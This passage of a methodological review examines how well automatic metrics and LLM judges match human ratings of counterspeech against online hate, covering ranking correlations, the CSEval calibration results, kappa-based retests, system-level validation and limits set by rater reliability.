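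Workers in the Reddit experiment judged all four fine-tuned configurations less relevant than the baseline, but only Fine-tuned 2 and 3 shared fewer words with the posts than the baseline did. Word overlap therefore matched the workers' judgments in two of the four cases, no better than chance.

### Automatic and human rankings

Cima and colleagues also merged all their automatic measures into one ranking of the seven configurations and compared it with the workers' merged rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

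| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without context and workers with context | 0.62 | 17 |
| ROUGE-based measures and workers without context | −0.05 | 10 |
| ROUGE-based measures and workers with context | −0.43 | 6 |
| BERTScore-based measures and workers with context | −0.71 | 3 |

Two unrelated rankings of seven items would have a tau of −0.43 or lower about 12% of the time, and −0.71 or lower about 1.5% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because −0.71 is the most extreme result from several comparisons.

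Word overlap was only one of seven measures, and the other six explain more of the conflict. The negative correlations therefore don't mean that higher overlap indicates lower relevance.

| Automatic measure | Three configurations without fine-tuning | Four fine-tuned configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among a configuration's replies | 0.56–0.62 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Ease of reading | 0.54–0.58 | 0.87–0.91 |
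| Difference from the baseline's replies | 0.49–0.61 (baseline excluded) | 0.88–0.90 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.04–0.06 | 0.13–0.18 |

The fine-tuned configurations score better on the first three measures, for reasons mostly unrelated to what the workers were asked. Each worker saw only two replies from each configuration, and so had little chance to notice a system repeating itself. The readability formula gives better scores to short words and sentences, so one-line remarks do well. The third measure, which Cima and colleagues use for adaptation to the conversation, rises as replies become less like the baseline's, but workers liked the baseline.

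Seven configurations is also a very small sample. Twelve of the 21 pairs compare a fine-tuned configuration with one that was not fine-tuned, so the correlations largely reflect that one difference. Six of the seven configurations were the best or worst in their groups in the automatic ranking. Extremes should be the easiest to tell apart, which makes the measures' failure more striking, but their performance on the 29 configurations that workers never rated is unknown.

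Cima and colleagues suggest that strong negative correlations could help build models that predict human ratings. But simply reversing this ranking would reward a system for being repetitive and hard to read.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score text in place of a human rater. The prompt usually contains the post, the reply, a definition of the criterion and the possible scores. Unlike ROUGE, a judge needs no model answer and can in principle recognise that the point about public finances answers the accusation.

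*CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) provides the main collection for testing such judges on counterspeech. Five systems, from older dialogue models to GPT-4, wrote 7,926 replies to hateful messages. Five experts, who had published papers or written theses on the subject, scored relevance, coherence and aggressiveness from 1 to 5, and suitableness from 1 to 3. After a second round of annotation, their agreement averaged an alpha of 0.68, far above the crowd's in the Reddit experiment. They disagreed most about suitableness.

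Hengle and colleagues also developed a way to calibrate a judge, using 500 of the rated replies:

1. A language model reads some examples with the experts' scores and drafts several sets of scoring instructions.
2. The judge applies each set, and the researchers keep those whose scores correlate best with the experts'.
3. The model sees the three replies on which it was furthest from the experts and revises its instructions.
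4. The researchers repeat the test and keep the best version.

They then compared this method with simpler judges and with measures of similarity to a human-written reply. The table shows Spearman correlations with the experts, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Relevance | Coherence | Aggressiveness | Suitableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
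| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.35 | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3, calibrated | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Mistral, calibrated | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, definition only | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, calibrated | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 did best on every criterion. The comparison slightly understates ROUGE's performance, because a high aggressiveness score means a worse reply, so a good measure of quality should correlate negatively with it. Reversing the sign of the aggressiveness correlation raises ROUGE-L's average correlation from 0.15 to 0.23, still far below calibrated GPT-4's 0.58.

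Calibration helped less than it appears to in the table. GPT-4 already averaged 0.53 when it wrote its own scoring steps without seeing any expert scores. For Mistral, calibration and self-written steps gave practically the same result (0.344 and 0.348).

Hengle and colleagues also averaged the four criteria into one score and tested whether it ranked replies as people did. All the judges scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on NDCG, a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. The researchers call these scores excellent, but random orderings can also score high. If five replies are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, a random order scores about 0.86 on average.

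### A harder test for judges

Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, obtained much worse results with the same collection. They had 12 open-weight models score 1,400 of its human-written replies and compared the scores using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes near misses less. The best result was 0.19, for coherence. For suitableness, no model's result was better than random scoring could plausibly produce. Four of the models, in 47 of their 48 tests, gave every reply a score of 1.

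Kappa is a stricter standard than correlation. A judge that scores every reply two points above the experts ranks the replies in the same order as they do but never gives the same score. Some of Alali and colleagues' judges had correlations of up to 0.43 despite low kappas. Such judges can still help to compare two systems, but their scores do not show whether either system is good enough to use.

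The models were also old and fairly small by late 2026 standards, and Alali and colleagues excluded closed models because their results are hard to replicate. But age and size cannot be the full explanation. In the original study, Mistral, given only a definition, had a correlation of 0.30 for suitableness, while the small Mistral model in the new study had −0.03.

The choice of replies probably affects agreement too. The original study mixed the output of very different systems, and it is easier to tell a confused reply from a fluent one than to rank competent replies. Experts gave 95% of the human-written replies a 1 or 2 for coherence, which left few differences for a judge to detect. Such low scores are odd for replies that the collection treats as references, and they make it harder to attribute all the disagreement to the judges.

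Alali and colleagues also asked the models to choose the better of two replies. Seeing texts side by side can improve people's judgements, but it did not consistently improve these models' judgements. On coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B matched the experts' preferences better when the researchers compared its separate scores for the two replies (kappa 0.35) than when it chose between them directly (0.25).

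### Judging systems instead of single replies

Researchers often want to know only which system is best. A measure that makes many mistakes on single replies can still rank systems correctly if its error rates are the same for every system. Suppose a program detects 60% of empathetic replies and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If 80% of system A's replies and 50% of system B's are empathetic, the program flags 52% of A's replies and 40% of B's, so A correctly ranks first. But if A expresses empathy in an unusual style and the program detects only 30% of its empathetic replies, A's figure falls to 28% and B wrongly ranks first.

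In *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) argue that researchers should test whether an automatic evaluator reproduces the human ranking of systems. They trained five classifiers as evaluators, using most of a set of 2,728 replies that five annotators had labelled. Four detect whether a reply uses facts, denounces the post, shows empathy or points out hypocrisy, and the fifth identifies the reply's stance towards the post's author.

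The researchers first tested each classifier on 100 labelled replies held out from its training. They then asked six language models to write new replies with or without each feature, and ranked the models by how well they did so. For the human ranking, two experts labelled 100 replies per model for each feature.

| Feature | Accuracy on single replies (F1) | Agreement with the human ranking (tau) |
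|---|---|---|
| Denouncing | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Facts | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Hypocrisy | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Empathy | 0.81 | Positive, not significant |
| Stance | 0.75 | Positive, not significant |

The hypocrisy classifier ranked the models almost perfectly, even though it was the least accurate on single replies. The empathy classifier was accurate on single replies but unreliable at ranking, so a researcher who chose between the two by accuracy alone would have picked the one that was worse at ranking models.

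The test used only six models, so a tau of 0.87 means that one pair out of 15 is in the wrong order, and another six models might give a different result. Zheng and colleagues trust a classifier if the 90% confidence interval for its tau excludes zero, which shows only that it ranks models better than chance. The features are also easier to define than quality. A classifier can detect empathy without measuring whether the empathy suits the post or would move anyone.

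### How often researchers check their judges

Yang and colleagues found almost no LLM judges in text-generation papers before 2023, but by 2025 more papers used them than used human evaluation. The figures have different denominators, which are easy to confuse.

| Papers | Number or share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Used an LLM judge | 46% | Papers from 2025 |
| Used human evaluation | 43% | Papers from 2025 |
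| Checked the judge against people | 16% | Papers from 2025 |
| Checked the judge against people | 254 (37%) | 679 papers with a judge, 2020–2025 |
| Checked the judge against people | 254 (59%) | 433 papers with both a judge and human evaluation, 2020–2025 |
| Checked the judge against people | 254 (8%) | All 3,334 papers, 2020–2025 |

About a third of the papers with a judge report a check. The last row makes the problem look worse because most of the papers it counts had no judge to check. After adjustment for year, task and conference, papers with a judge were 28% more likely to include human evaluation than papers without a judge, so judges have not simply replaced people.

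Yang and colleagues used 70 papers that researchers had annotated by hand to examine more closely how well judges matched people. Correlations were moderately high for overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. Agreement with people on overall quality is therefore weak evidence that the same judge can score a specific criterion such as adequacy.

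### When judges agree only with each other

Some researchers compare several judges with one another. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) used three small language models to score counterspeech from 1 to 5 and reported good agreement between them. Two of them were also used in the paper's experiments, so the researchers added a third that was not.

Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, because models learn from similar data and can share mistakes. In Alali and colleagues' study, models compared the coherence of replies to the same post. OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts. The experts rated about half of the pairs as ties, so models that rarely choose "tie" could agree with each other and still differ from the experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the scoring instructions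 without human labels made model judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated texts about human rights cases. The models agreed with one another on comprehensiveness more than three human annotators did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but their correlations with the annotators' average were only 0.16 to 0.33.

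These correlations are partly low because the human average is unreliable. Even a perfect judge cannot correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. If R is the reliability of the average rating, the highest correlation to expect is

r = √R

With an alpha of 0.09, the average of three annotators' ratings has a reliability of about 0.23, so a judge's expected correlation with that average is limited to about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is more than two-thirds of that limit. The model may be a fairly good judge, but the three annotators agree too little to show that.

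### Faults that judges inherit from raters

The same limit applies to the Reddit experiment. For relevance, the average of 244 ratings has a reliability of about 0.49, so a perfect judge's scores would correlate with it at about 0.70. For persuading the author, that correlation would be about 0.57.

Noise in human ratings makes a good judge look worse than it is, but a bad judge can still score well if it shares the raters' errors. If workers reward polite wording regardless of content, a judge that does the same will match them better than one whose scores don't depend on politeness. Calibrating a judge on those workers' scores will then train it to make the same error.

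On the Reddit data, use of imperatives such as "Please stop" correlated at 0.93 with average adequacy across the seven configurations. A program that only counted imperatives would therefore rank the configurations very well by adequacy, without processing the post being answered.

Researchers can catch such shortcuts by changing one property of a text and checking whether the score changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that judges' scores stayed stable when only the surface of a text changed (0.945) but responded much less when the property being judged changed (0.319). The scores tended to change when a claim covered more cases but not when it became more certain. For counterspeech, such a judge might give the same score to "migrants may pay more tax than they receive" and "migrants certainly pay more tax than they receive", although the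 difference in certainty matters for factual accuracy.

Model judges can also fail to separate criteria, as people do in a halo effect. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities of a summary were more strongly correlated with each other than human scores were. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the halo varied widely among 12 newer judges of essays. Eight showed less of it than the more halo-prone of the human raters, so some judges may separate criteria better than some people do.

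Persuasiveness is the hardest quality to score automatically. CSEval has no separate criterion for it, and a language model that matched crowd workers' ratings perfectly would only reproduce their guesses about how a stranger would react, since neither the model nor the workers have information about what the author did next. Even classifiers trained on the outcomes of real conversations predicted those outcomes poorly.

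### Where judges are useful

Rating counterspeech means reading abuse for hours, and Alali and colleagues cite the emotional strain on annotators as a reason to automate. A language model does not get tired or upset. If the model is open-weight and both it and its settings are fixed, other researchers can also repeat the scoring at little cost, which is much harder with crowd workers.

Language-model judges can match people well on some tasks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge comparing the quality of arguments agreed with the majority of human participants 72% of the time. In 84% of comparisons, it matched the rest of the group at least as well as a left-out participant did. This result covers only one topic and one judge, so a counterspeech study would need to check its own judge against human ratings on each criterion.

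The Reddit experiment could have used a judge to read all 4,608 replies. Workers rated only 140, and the selection rule had removed every toxic one. A judge could have flagged replies that insult the author, agree with the post or make a factual claim. People could then have checked the flagged replies and a random sample of the rest, which is needed to find what the judge missed.

Speed would also help in a live trial, where the reply has to go out within a day. A judge could score both candidate replies in seconds, before one is picked at random and sent. Researchers could then compare the judge's scores with what the authors did, without relying on human ratings as the standard.
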